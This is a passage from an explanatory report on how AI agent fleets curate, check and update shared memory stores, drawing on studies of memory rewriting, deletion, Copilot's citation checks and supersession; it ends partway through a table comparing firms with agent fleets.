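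Some designs let only the curation agent change the store. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a design for company agents, a separate curator starts after each task. It receives the full log, a shorter version of it, feedback on the answer and the related entries. It can read, create, update and delete entries, and is instructed to keep a small set of records that will help later agents finish related tasks in fewer steps. An operator can get a similar effect with Anthropic's stores by making one store read-only for the agents doing ordinary work.

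### What a curator does to entries

Curation starts with deciding what to admit. In *CoMem* (2026), agents first collect lessons privately, and a lesson enters the collective store only after it has been used enough and has produced better-than-average results, so one lucky deployment would not qualify it. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a longer review. One agent turns an approved edit into entries, or writes nothing if it finds no reusable knowledge. Other agents then scan each candidate entry for exposed passwords, unsafe code and personal data, and check whether it conflicts with existing entries.

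Merging combines entries with the same content. A curator could turn the eight billing entries into one, which would also remove the false impression of independent support. The system in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) represents each skill's text as a list of numbers and merges a new skill with its nearest neighbour if their similarity is at least 0.8. This catches duplicates with little computation, but it could also merge "run migrate.sh" with "don't run migrate.sh", because the two texts are very similar.

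Generalizing replaces particular entries with a rule that covers more cases. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM that extracts one to three lessons from each task and condenses them into guidelines, recording how many lessons support each one. From entries about the billing, payroll and shipping services, a curator might write, "Run the migration script before restarting any service." This rule would help an agent deploy a service that is new to the fleet, unless the service uses the rebuilt deployment system. No agent has observed that the rule holds for every service, so the curator has added a claim of its own.

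A model that rewrites the whole store to correct one wrong or incomplete entry can accidentally alter any of the others. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) therefore gives each entry an identifier so that a curator can change one entry at a time, and it also records how often agents marked each entry helpful or harmful. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026), the model lists only the passages to replace, insert or delete, and an ordinary program copies every other character.

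Deleting is the simplest operation, but a curator needs a way to choose what to delete. The autoresearch system removes a skill after five iterations in which its agent didn't select it. Like GitHub's 28-day expiry, this rule removes rarely used lessons first. Other systems delete entries that have led to poor results, which requires some way of judging results.

### A service that cleans memory between sessions

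Anthropic's cleaning job, called dreaming, performs all five operations in one pass. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds in the session logs. The operator can choose the model and give instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. A dream takes a few minutes to a few hours, and its price is roughly proportional to the number and length of the sessions it reads. Anthropic still labels the feature a research preview.

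Dreams can run on a schedule. The operator can let them update memory automatically or review the changes first, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. An operator who dislikes the result can discard it and keep the old store.

The operator has less control over single entries. Anthropic warns that an instruction to change a particular sentence generally has no effect, because a dream synthesizes its inputs instead of editing their text. Anyone who wants to fix the migrate.sh entry has to do so separately afterwards. A dream also draws only on the store and the logs, so its output can reflect the engineers' rebuild of the deployment system only if some agent's session shows signs of it.

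The announcement's one figure for dreaming comes from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. In Harvey's own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks after dreaming helped them remember workarounds for file types and tools. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate or the number of tasks, and the figure doesn't measure what happens to a store after many dreams in succession. GitHub considered running an offline curation service for Copilot but decided against it because of the complexity and expense.

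### Choosing which records to keep

Much of the evidence for curation comes from selecting memories without rewriting them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents that store each past task with the actions they took. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. For each new task, the software finds the records of the most similar past tasks and gives them to the agent as examples.

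The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agents' output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the stored record is good, but an agent that copies a bad record repeats its mistake, and if the software then stores the result, two records contain the mistake.

The researchers compared policies for adding and deleting records, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The table shows each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

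| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting records | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Add only results that match the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
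| The same, with deletion | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

In the health-records task, 248 selected records beat 2,411 unselected ones by 30 percentage points. The last row combines two kinds of deletion. One removes records rarely retrieved in a given period. The other removes records that have served as examples several times if the average result on those tasks is too low. Deleting by results alone did best for driving, at 51.8%, and for network attacks, at 67.7%.

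Xiong and colleagues also tested the driving agent with the correct answers filled in for the same past tasks. When the agent stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, it fell further and further behind these error-free versions. When it stored only good results, it caught up and eventually did slightly better. With correct answers filled in, a store of about 1,200 records did about as well as one with 2,100, so the extra records added little besides errors.

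These results depend on a reliable judge. "Known answer" in the table means that software compared the output with an answer key, as a stand-in for careful human review. A company's fleet seldom has an answer key. When a language model was the judge, deleting records based on results lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model sometimes rejected useful records.

*Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents*, a summary for managers from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, compares this pruning to auditing a company's playbooks. It describes storing everything as worse than adding nothing. That is true of the health-records and driving agents, but for network attacks the two approaches differed by a quarter of a percentage point.

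The bad records in this study were mistaken rather than stale, since the right answer to each task never changed. The closest the researchers came to testing a changing world was to sort the tasks into three groups and give them to the agents one group at a time. Performance stayed near its usual level, but this test changed only which questions came up, not which answers were true.

### Later work on deletion

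*Forget to Improve* (2026) comes closer to the problem of decay because its test stores contained stale entries and entries planted by an attacker. Its curator scores each entry by subtracting the harm it could do from its expected value and dividing the result by its size, then uses that score to decide what to keep, share and trust. The agents recovered the accuracy lost to the bad entries, at 38% to 64% of the cost of keeping everything.

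A small store can also be enough for a fixed range of work. Over one training run in *SkillFlow* (2026), agents created about 63 skills and kept 11, which covered all seven kinds of task. Two sudden rounds of pruning removed 14 and 8 skills. The paper presents this as evidence that creating too many skills and then pruning works better than steady growth, although the size of the final library alone can't establish that.

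Skills can stop helping even when the outside world stays the same. *SkillForge* (2026) trained a model while the model built up a library of skills, and found that some skills were useful at first but later interfered with its work, usually because the procedure had become too rigid for the case at hand. Retiring such skills and revising others gave a relative improvement of up to 7.8% over the best competing method. The experiments used a small model (7 billion parameters) and one training run per setup.

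A rule for retiring skills still depends on the judge that evaluates their results. *Beyond Gain* (2026), which studies when to retire skills, cites earlier work in which deletions silently stopped because the judge was too ready to pass bad results. An operator looking at the skill library would not notice the failure, because every skill would appear to work.

How much to delete also depends on the model that reads the store. Jayaram and colleagues found that a strong model kept improving as they gave it more guidelines, and concluded that the right amount of memory depends on the model. A pruning rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini might therefore delete entries that a later model could use.

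### Good experience, bad lessons

Selection leaves the text of surviving records unchanged, but merging, generalizing and correcting all rewrite it, and a store that runs for months will go through many rewrites. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeated consolidation, in which a model rewrites records of past tasks into general lessons. In the central tests, the records were successful attempts or correct solutions, so mistaken experience can't explain why the memories became faulty.

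One test used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. A published method called Agent Workflow Memory distilled past purchases into reusable procedures. The agent's success rate on 50 new tasks was 0.64 with procedures drawn from 8 examples, but 0.20 with procedures drawn from 128, the same as with no memory. Agents that read the purchase logs directly maintained their performance as the number of examples grew. One of the WebShop memory stores contained a procedure that made the agent keep clicking through to the next page of results instead of buying anything, and removing it raised the success rate.

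One test used 19 ARC-AGI-style grid puzzles, in which a solver must work out a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without any memory. It then received the puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions, and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it solved at least 18.

The paper's abstract misstates this result, giving 54% as GPT-5.4's failure rate on the puzzles. In the body, Zhang and colleagues write that it fails on 46% and succeeds on 54%.

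The choice of puzzles also explains part of the fall from 100%. A model that solves a puzzle once may fail on the next try, so if a set includes only puzzles it has solved, the model's score will usually drop the second time. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, the model scored 70% with lessons written in one pass, rather than nearly 100%, and 56% with lessons updated puzzle by puzzle.

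A fairer test used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Over ten runs, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation, and 38.5% after ten rounds. That 20-point drop is smaller than a loss of half, but well above the variation between runs, which was about 5 points.

Some of the harm doesn't show up in the averages. After one round, when the average had barely moved, GPT-5.4 failed all ten attempts on 11 of the 33 puzzles. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time, well above its success rate on the full set without memory. The lessons were already helping it solve some puzzles and causing it to fail others every time. After ten rounds, it failed every attempt on 13 puzzles, and its success rate on the rest had fallen to about 64%.

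### Frontier models that manage their own memory

The damage might come from poorly designed memory software, so Zhang and colleagues also let four recent models manage their own memory. Each ran inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, at maximum reasoning effort. It could freely inspect, revise and delete its memory over 400 steps, and the researchers tested it on 50 puzzles along the way.

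| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models ended below their best scores. The researchers write that every model falls to or below its no-memory level, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its own.

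Each of the 50 test puzzles is worth 2 points, so GPT-5.5's best score beat its starting point by one puzzle. The highest of several noisy scores is also likely to be lucky, which exaggerates any later drop. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 11 fewer puzzles at step 400 than at their best, and luck is a less convincing explanation for those drops.

The researchers saw the same pattern in seven published memory systems. They conclude that more capable models reach their best score at a different point but still decline afterwards. Their figures suggest that more capable models also decline less. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the average drop from the best score to step 400 was 20 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 11 with Claude Sonnet 5. On WebShop the drops were about 13 and 3 points. A drop from the best score can't be negative, so 3 points may be little more than noise.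 Individual systems varied, and Mem0 did worse on AppWorld with the stronger model.

Two other explanations had little support. Long prompts can confuse models, so the researchers padded the puzzle prompt with unrelated problems, up to about 790,000 tokens, but accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points. They also used a program to search for a better prompt for the damaged memory. The best one raised accuracy from 48% to 66%, and it told the model to treat remembered strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning. In terms of the earlier condition for a harmful store, this lowers the chance that an agent follows a bad entry but leaves the entry in place.

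### Three ways that lessons go wrong

The researchers read through the damaged stores and describe three mechanisms.

Misgrouping means drawing one lesson from cases that don't belong together. The puzzles came from six families, each with its own rule for which objects in the grid to change, such as the largest object, those of one colour, or those inside a frame. In one run, after ten rounds with the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4's memory held a single entry, an instruction to find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The next puzzle required erasing every object of one colour. With the entry in its memory, the model looked for a frame and failed all ten test grids. Without it, the same model wrote an eight-line program that passed all ten.

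When GPT-5.4 could decide what to keep, it collected clean examples of all six puzzle families, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. When it had to draw lessons from every eight puzzles, it regularly merged families. A weaker curator can do worse. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the small model GPT-5-nano once merged 50 entries into one in a single update, shrinking the store from about 48,500 characters to 2,000. Agents using the store then won between 6 and 13 fewer of their 48 games.

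Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they hold. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5.4 wrote a good starting memory, and GPT-5-nano updated it 200 times. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries began with an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp while planning and fetching, though the lamp matters in only one of the six types of task. The memory had also lost concrete advice, such as that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. An agent running on a mid-sized Qwen model won 41 of 48 games with the starting memory, 22 with the final one and 19 with none.

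Repeated rewriting can remove detail from a memory even when the evidence never changes. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite its memory of one puzzle 50 times. The puzzle was about the largest object, and the first-round entry gives maximum size as an example of what to look for. By the fiftieth round, the entry mentions only the maximum of some numeric attribute, so the next solver has to guess which attribute.

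Overfitting is the opposite problem, in which lessons become too narrow. When the researchers fed the model puzzles from one family over and over, its memory kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A fleet that deploys the billing service every week could end up with a deployment procedure full of timings specific to that service, which wouldn't help it deploy payroll. Telling a curator to generalize less might keep it from dropping the conditions on its lessons, but would probably make overfitting worse.

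All three mechanisms produce mistaken entries, and none involves a true lesson becoming outdated because the world changed. The frame entry accurately described some puzzles, but the model made it false by treating it as true of all of them.

### Why deleting helped and rewriting hurt

To find out which part of a memory update causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do. In each version of the experiment, the model received the same 400 puzzles in the same order and updated its memory after each one.

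| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the raw records | 76.6% |

Without memory the model scored 38.6%, so even the most damaged store was slightly better than nothing here.

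The clearest comparison is between 43.2% with rewriting allowed and 64.0% without it, because the model could add and delete in both versions. Allowing rewriting lowered the result by almost 21 points, nearly two thirds of the gap to the raw records. Allowing deletion raised it by 14 points when the model could otherwise only add. The paper's similar claim, that forbidding rewriting alone recovers most of the gap, is less careful, because the row it labels that way is the add-only version, which recovers 6.8 of the 33.4 points.

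The ranking was the same when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles, and when it could decide whether to update. Across these four settings, the add-and-delete version beat the rewriting version by 11 to 24 points. The scores for the restricted versions seem to come from single runs, so a difference of 5 points could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because the results agree across settings.

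The model also did better when it couldn't see its earlier lessons, by 20 points in the add-only versions. A model that reads an old lesson about frames seems to look for frames in the next puzzle. But hiding the store isn't practical, because the model then can't tell what it has already recorded. With updates every eight puzzles, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries. These eventually outgrew its context, and hiding the store hadn't helped even before then. Even the best lesson-writing version scored about 7 points lower than the raw records, presumably because the model lost detail when it first turned each puzzle into a lesson.

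Fewer, larger updates did less damage. When the model rewrote its memory only after every 32 puzzles, it finished at 59%, and with updates every eight puzzles its score rose between the hundredth puzzle and the last. The sharp decline with one update per puzzle therefore did not occur on every schedule. An Anthropic dream reads up to 100 sessions at a time, so it resembles the schedules with larger updates. But each dream starts from the text the last one wrote, so any condition dropped from that text is lost unless it is still in the old logs.

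The difference between deleting and rewriting makes sense because deleting can lose something true, like the one surviving piece of contrary evidence that protected the agent in *MemDoctor*, but can't create a false rule. Rewriting can do both, and the new version then becomes the evidence for the next rewrite. The results don't show that every correction is harmful. Replacing "run migrate.sh" with "the new system alters the database itself" changes a single entry based on a new observation, whereas the model in the experiment could rewrite any lesson at any update.

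### Raw records against distilled lessons

An operator could avoid the losses from rewriting by letting agents read the records themselves. Zhang and colleagues found this hard to improve on. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini won 91% of its games with logs of past games in its context, 75% with the best of three methods for writing lessons, and 52% with no memory. Each log was a summary of one game, and no model had merged or generalized the logs. Results were closer on AppWorld, where one lesson-writing method beat every version of the logs with Claude Haiku 4.5.

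In a further test, GPT-5.4 could keep a raw record, delete one or turn several into a lesson. It quickly filled its space for raw records and wrote few lessons. The raw records accounted for nearly all the gain, while the lessons alone did no better than an empty memory. Using both added a few points. According to the abstract, this free choice doubled accuracy compared with forced rewriting. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, because the ten-run averages in the appendix are much closer. With updates after every puzzle, accuracy was 49% with free choice and 43% with forced rewriting, and with updates after every eight, forced rewriting was ahead.

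The researchers don't recommend keeping raw records forever. Histories grow without limit, and an agent can't easily combine pieces of many old logs into a method for a new problem, so they expect that transfer will eventually need some form of abstraction. By their figures, each puzzle with its solution took up about 600 tokens, so a context of a million tokens would hold about 1,600 of them. A fleet of 1,000 agents that each finished ten tasks a day would produce that many records in under four hours, and the log of a real deployment is much longer than a puzzle. After that, the fleet needs a search system to choose which records each agent reads, and the search can return stale results.

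Adding records may also stop helping well before space runs out. In one test of prompt length, the researchers showed three models 400 solved puzzles, then 1,200. None improved, and Claude Opus 5 went from 87.6% to 86.0%, a difference well within chance.

A compromise is to write lessons but keep the records behind them. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), each lesson links to an explanation of why an attempt succeeded or failed, which links to the raw log, so an agent that doubts a lesson can check its source. Agents with these links did 3.2 points better than agents with the same lessons alone. The share of tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of the remaining failures are ordinary variation, since an agent that repeats a task without memory also sometimes fails where it had succeeded.

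Curation has to preserve the links between lessons and their sources. Jayaram and colleagues report that their system silently dropped the record of where lessons came from as it condensed them. They also saw a guideline with many supporting lessons make results worse. Without these links, a later curator can judge a guideline only by how many lessons support it.

The study by Zhang and colleagues tested one agent's memory on tasks whose answers stayed the same. A shared store would probably be harder to consolidate because it receives more kinds of work at once, and batches of mixed tasks damaged memory faster than uniform ones. Changing conditions would also weaken the case for raw records. The log of the version 13 deployment will always be an accurate account of that day, including the successful run of migrate.sh, but an agent that repeats those steps after the engineers rebuild the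 system will lock the billing tables.

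## Checking entries against evidence when they are used

The log of the version 13 deployment can't show that the engineers have since rebuilt the deployment system, but an agent can find out by reading the system's code before it runs migrate.sh. In this kind of check at use, the agent tests an entry against its source just before relying on it. An operator who trusts such checks can leave stale entries in the store and spend effort only on entries that agents are about to act on.

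### How Copilot checks an entry

GitHub built Copilot's memory around this idea. The version number in its January 2026 example is an API version, which identifies the edition of a service that other programs are using. It appears in the client code, the server code and the documentation, and the memory entry cites the file and line of each copy.

An agent that later wants to apply the rule opens the three cited lines in its current branch, then renews or corrects the entry. It should also write a correction if any of those lines no longer exists.

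The check does some of the cleaning that a curation agent would otherwise do. According to GitHub's documentation, for example, Copilot can store facts from proposals that developers later rejected, because an agent will find that the current code doesn't support them. The 28-day expiry removes entries that nobody opens, but it can also remove lessons that are rarely needed. A task that needs an entry and comes up at random about once a week has a 98% chance of recurring within 28 days, compared with 27% for one that comes up about once a quarter.

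Checking the version-number rule can also require judgment. Suppose a developer updates the version number in the client and the server but not in the documentation, so the three cited lines no longer match. Either the rule has lapsed and the agent should correct the entry, or the developer has broken the rule and the agent should point out the omission, as GitHub wants its code reviewer to do. The agent can't tell which from the cited lines, because they show only what the code is, not what it should be. If it wrongly decides that the rule has lapsed, it discards a good rule just when the developer needed to be reminded of it.

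A citation must also point to the right place. If the billing entry cites migrate.sh, the check passes after the rebuild because the engineers left the script in the code. The entry would have to cite the deployment configuration, where the change happened. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory design for coding agents, has the same problem. It ties each claim to the exact content that verified it, and when that content changes, the software withdraws the claim instead of leaving the agent to judge it. This protects against an agent that forgets to check, but a claim tied only to migrate.sh would still remain in memory after the rebuild.

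### Why GitHub didn't build a curation service

Besides complexity and expense, GitHub gives the reason that agents would still need a way to reconcile entries with the code when they read them. This applies to any curator, because the code can change an hour after the curator cleans the entries, and an entry can be true on one branch and false on another at the same time.

GitHub describes the problem as "hard to solve, but easy to verify." To discover the version-number rule, an agent had to see the right change and work out what it implied. Checking the cited lines takes three short reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

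Checking entries at use can take more work than checking them on a regular schedule. If a check takes 36 seconds, an entry that agents use fifty times a year needs 30 minutes of checking a year, compared with about 7 minutes if a curator checks it every 30 days. An entry that agents use twice a year needs just over a minute. The extra checks on popular entries protect agents during the weeks between a curator's visits.

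### What GitHub measured

In GitHub's test with planted false entries, the agents caught them in every case. GitHub doesn't give the number of cases, and they were fairly easy, since the citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines and an agent could expose the entry just by opening them. An entry whose citation is real and relevant but no longer complete, as with migrate.sh, would be a harder test.

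In a second test, GitHub had agents fill the store while working through old tasks in each project, and deliberately included too many entries from abandoned branches. With this store, the code reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that are correct) rose by 3%, and its recall (the share of real problems it finds) rose by 4%.

These figures, like the 90% and 83% acceptance rates from GitHub's trial with working developers, come from the company itself. They compare agents with memory to agents without it, not an old store to a young one. GitHub also hasn't compared agents that check entries with agents that trust them, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from checking.

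Its later announcements don't fill the gap. In May, GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced an off switch for each project and better guidance on deleting entries, but reported no new measurements. The feature was still in public preview.

### Choosing what to check

Copilot's agents can check everything they apply because each check takes only a few file reads. When checking takes longer, an agent has to choose what to check, and it may choose badly. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line notes about a declining business and let them open the source records of two before deciding what to do. According to one note, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and should not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn that finding, and any agent that opened the note's source would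 see the newer record too.

In the first run, agents opened that source in about one episode in five and followed the stale note in 77% of episodes. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agents' two choices with the discount record, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. Agents that saw the correction nearly always accepted it, so the failure was in choosing what to look at. Ten more models, nearly all from other companies, showed the same pattern.

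Agents seem not to have checked the note because it sounded settled. When neutral text replaced the bad result and the prohibition, they opened the note's source 67% of the time. This could be a particular weakness of checking entries at use, since an agent that reads "don't do this" can do something else and never test whether the prohibition still holds.

Letting agents check more records helped a great deal. They opened the critical source in 5% of episodes when they could open one record, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. One sentence of advice, which told agents to prefer notes that state a limit on one of the available options, also helped. In a store with three such notes, it raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. But the stale note was one of the three and ruled out the most tempting option, so the advice pointed agents toward that note. Showing the date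 of each latest record had no measurable benefit. The scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often prohibitions go stale in real stores.

Whether an entry deserves a check also depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a stored delivery address, which may be good enough for one shipment but need checking before another where a mistake would do more harm. As a rough rule, a check is worthwhile if the chance that the entry is wrong, multiplied by the loss from acting on a wrong entry, outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose an entry has a 5% chance of being stale and a check takes a minute. If acting on a stale entry would waste ten minutes, the expected loss is 30 seconds and the agent should act without checking. If it would lock the billing tables and take engineers two hours to fix, the expected loss is six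 minutes and the agent should check.

### Recording when a fact stopped being true

A store can save agents some of these checks by recording changes as they arrive. It can use supersession, which means marking an old entry as replaced by a newer one and no longer serving it as current. It can also give each fact a validity period, the dates between which it held. GitHub instead uses 28 days for every entry, which is too long for a port number that will change tomorrow and too short for a convention that will last ten years. *SodaMem* (2026), another memory design, records when somebody mentioned a fact, when the event happened and when the fact was valid, and keeps no lasting claim without a supporting passage of source text.

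It is difficult to recognize when a new entry replaces an old one. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, argues that text similarity can't reveal this. "The service runs on port 8000" and "the service runs on port 8080" differ by one number, so they look more alike than two differently worded sentences that both give port 8000.

Yadav measured the similarity of 98 pairs of texts. Pairs that restated the same fact averaged 0.80, and pairs that contradicted each other averaged 0.81. The abstract reports a score of 0.59 for telling contradictions from duplicates, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in the body of the paper, that score is for telling duplicates from all other pairs, including unrelated ones that are easy to rule out. The near-identical averages suggest that the score for contradictions alone would be close to guessing.

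The same data suggest that a store that merges entries by similarity could merge contradictory ones. By Yadav's figures, 12 of the 22 contradicting pairs score at least 0.8, the level at which the autoresearch system described earlier merges two skills. A set of 98 pairs and one similarity model can't prove that no threshold will work, but changing one value will usually be a smaller edit than rewording a sentence.

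Yadav's software, MemStrata, compares the parts of a fact instead. When it receives "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 3600 seconds in config.py," it separates the subject (the setting), the relation (its value) and the object (3600). It looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation. If it finds one with the value 1800, it adds an end date to the old entry and links it to the new one. If the value is the same, it treats the new entry as a duplicate, and if there is no match, as a new fact. This step needs no language model or similarity threshold. Later searches cover only current entries, but the old ones are kept for questions about the past.

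The tests used 90 facts, in four groups, that each changed once. The old and new versions differed only in the changed value, and no label such as "outdated" showed which was current. The table shows the results when the model had to answer every question.

| What changed | Outdated answers, similarity search | Outdated answers, MemStrata | Correct answers, similarity search | Correct answers, MemStrata |
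|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code details | 40% | 3% | 63% | 93% |
| Configuration settings | 35% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Versions of software libraries | 15% | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| API details | 35% | 0% | 65% | 95% |

Similarity search did best on library versions, probably because a model can guess that the higher number is newer. The paper's main comparison, 95% to 100% correct against 20% to 47%, comes from tests in which the model could decline to answer. It often declined when using similarity search, so the table is a fairer measure of how often agents would act on outdated facts.

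MemStrata also did about as well as similarity search on facts that hadn't changed, answering 41 of 50 questions correctly, compared with 43 for similarity search. An earlier version that merged similar entries got only 31, which fits the evidence that rewriting damages a store. Supersession changes an entry's status but not its text.

The method's main weakness is that it needs sentences that follow fixed patterns. It handled about 97% of the changes in these tests, which all had that form, with a single value to replace. On messier text it handled about 44%, though Yadav excluded that test from the results as flawed. Most lessons in a fleet's store don't follow fixed patterns either. For example, "Run migrate.sh before restarting" and "The new system alters the database itself" have different subjects and relations, so MemStrata's rule would treat both as current. The tests also used only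 one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and the paper is a draft by the product's own developer.

A system can use a model to judge the harder cases. *MEMOIR* (2026) looks for pairs of entries with a similarity of at least 0.85 and wording that suggests a conflict, then asks a model three differently framed questions about each pair. If at least two of the answers indicate that the newer entry replaces the older, the software retires the older one without deleting it. This handles looser wording, but pairs below the threshold never reach the model. Only 9 of Yadav's 22 contradicting pairs scored 0.85 or more, though *MEMOIR* may measure similarity differently. A remark about a broken leg and a note about cycling to work would probably score far below the threshold.

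Keeping the history can also hurt if agents see it at the wrong time. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a test of agent memory over long periods, a store of dated versions led to 72 correct answers out of 81, against 79 for the same history in plain prose. The versioned store had shown superseded values to the answering model. The difference is only seven questions, but it is consistent with Murshed's finding that undated old versions do harm when they stay in the results.

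Supersession works only if somebody records the new fact. If the engineers rebuild the deployment system and nobody writes that down, the old entry is still treated as current until an agent checks it or fails because of it. Zhou and colleagues' method would retire such an entry, but only after it had caused repeated failures.

### Knowledge without a source to look up

Checking an entry when it is used works best for facts that an agent can quickly look up in an authoritative source. For example, an agent can read the value of SESSION_TIMEOUT from config.py in a second, and the file is authoritative because the service takes the setting from it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code combines standing project notes with searches of the live files, so that it can treat a note as a hypothesis until it has checked the files.

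However, a shared store helps least with facts like this, because remembering a setting that an agent can find in a second saves almost nothing. Entries such as the version-number rule save more, because an agent would struggle to discover the rule but can easily look at the three lines. The most valuable lessons may be ones that took a lot of work to learn and take nearly as much to test.

Judgments about people are often hard to check. Copilot stores personal preferences as well as facts about code, sometimes with a quotation from the user. Suppose a developer asked for short explanations in March. The quotation shows that they made the request, but not whether they want a short explanation of an unfamiliar database failure in June. GitHub's documentation leaves it to Copilot's "best judgment" whether a preference still applies. Copilot could ask the developer, but if it asks every time,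 storing the preference saves them no effort.

A causal lesson is a claim that one thing leads to another, such as the note that targeted discounts hurt retention. An agent can open the source record and confirm that the company once measured a loss. That was enough in Nakayashiki's experiment because a newer record was available there, but usually nobody has repeated the measurement. To find out whether a discount would hurt retention now, the company would have to offer one and see who leaves, which the note was meant to make unnecessary.

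Writers can make some causal lessons easier to check by recording the conditions the lessons depend on. "Run migrate.sh before restarting, because the deployment configuration has no database step" is better than the original entry because an agent can check the configuration for a database step in a few seconds. If it finds one, the lesson is in doubt. Even if it doesn't, a condition that nobody recorded may have changed.

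### Testing a strategy against recorded history

Strategies are even harder to check. Suppose an agent has learned from long searches for faster programs that after several failed attempts it is better to start afresh than to keep refining the best version so far. No file contains the answer, and one more search would be weak evidence because the result of each search depends heavily on luck.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and two universities, found a way in *Dream-RSI* to test such strategies without repeating all the work. Their agents search for better programs through many attempts, each starting from an earlier attempt or from scratch. The software records every attempt with its score, so a finished search forms a tree. A separate program, the exploration policy, decides which branches to continue, how many attempts to run at once and when to stop.

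To test a new policy, the software runs it on the recorded tree. The policy starts at the root and chooses a branch, and the software reveals the result the original search got there, so no agent has to write or run any code. Another agent reads the results and rewrites the policy. After several versions, the best one directs the next real search, which adds another tree to the collection. The researchers call the replay "dreaming," but it is unrelated to Anthropic's cleaning job of the same name. Shivam explains in a September press account, *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, that the underlying model doesn't necessarily change.

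Zheng and colleagues compared this with searches that kept the starting policy throughout. In four tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors, the improved policy reached similar speeds with about half the attempts in two, and produced code 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast in the other two. On a statistical program, the average running time on six datasets fell from 3,587 to 2,931 milliseconds, with 317 agent calls instead of 550. But the new program was slower on five of the datasets, and the whole improvement came from the sixth, which was large. On three mathematical problems, the improved policy did better on one, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third.

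The researchers also tried distilling past searches into written advice for the agents. On the one task they report, this lowered the final performance of both the fixed and the improved policy. They suggest that the advice may have narrowed the search. The recorded tree of those searches was still useful to test against.

Replay can check a strategy only against attempts already made. If a new policy would have continued a branch that the original search abandoned, the tree has no result for that continuation, so the policy can look no better than one that would have stopped there. The recorded scores can also become outdated. Zheng and colleagues kept the models and the scoring fixed, but a company that changes its graphics processors will have trees full of measurements from machines it no longer uses, and would have to rerun the attempts to update them.

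## Whether a coordinated AI population escapes the causes of human forgetting

Checking entries, rerunning old attempts and rewriting procedures all take labour that human organizations rarely set aside. A fleet of agents can supply it more easily, and the case for treating decay as a solvable problem rests largely on that difference. The case has four premises:

- Agents don't resign or keep know-how in their heads, so the fleet loses nothing when one of them stops work.
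- They share goals and their labour is cheap, so upkeep doesn't get neglected.
- A bigger fleet has more labour to spend on upkeep.
- Each new generation of models can repair what earlier ones got wrong.

If all four hold, an operator can raise the retention rate until further gains are no longer worth the money. The table compares firms and fleets of AI agents on the five causes of forgetting found in human organizations.

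| Cause | In a firm | In a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People leave | Their skill goes with them | Every session ends with a full loss of context, and a change of model replaces every agent at once |
| Know-how never gets written down | It stays in people's heads for years | It disappears with the session, though the raw record keeps what the agent did and saw |
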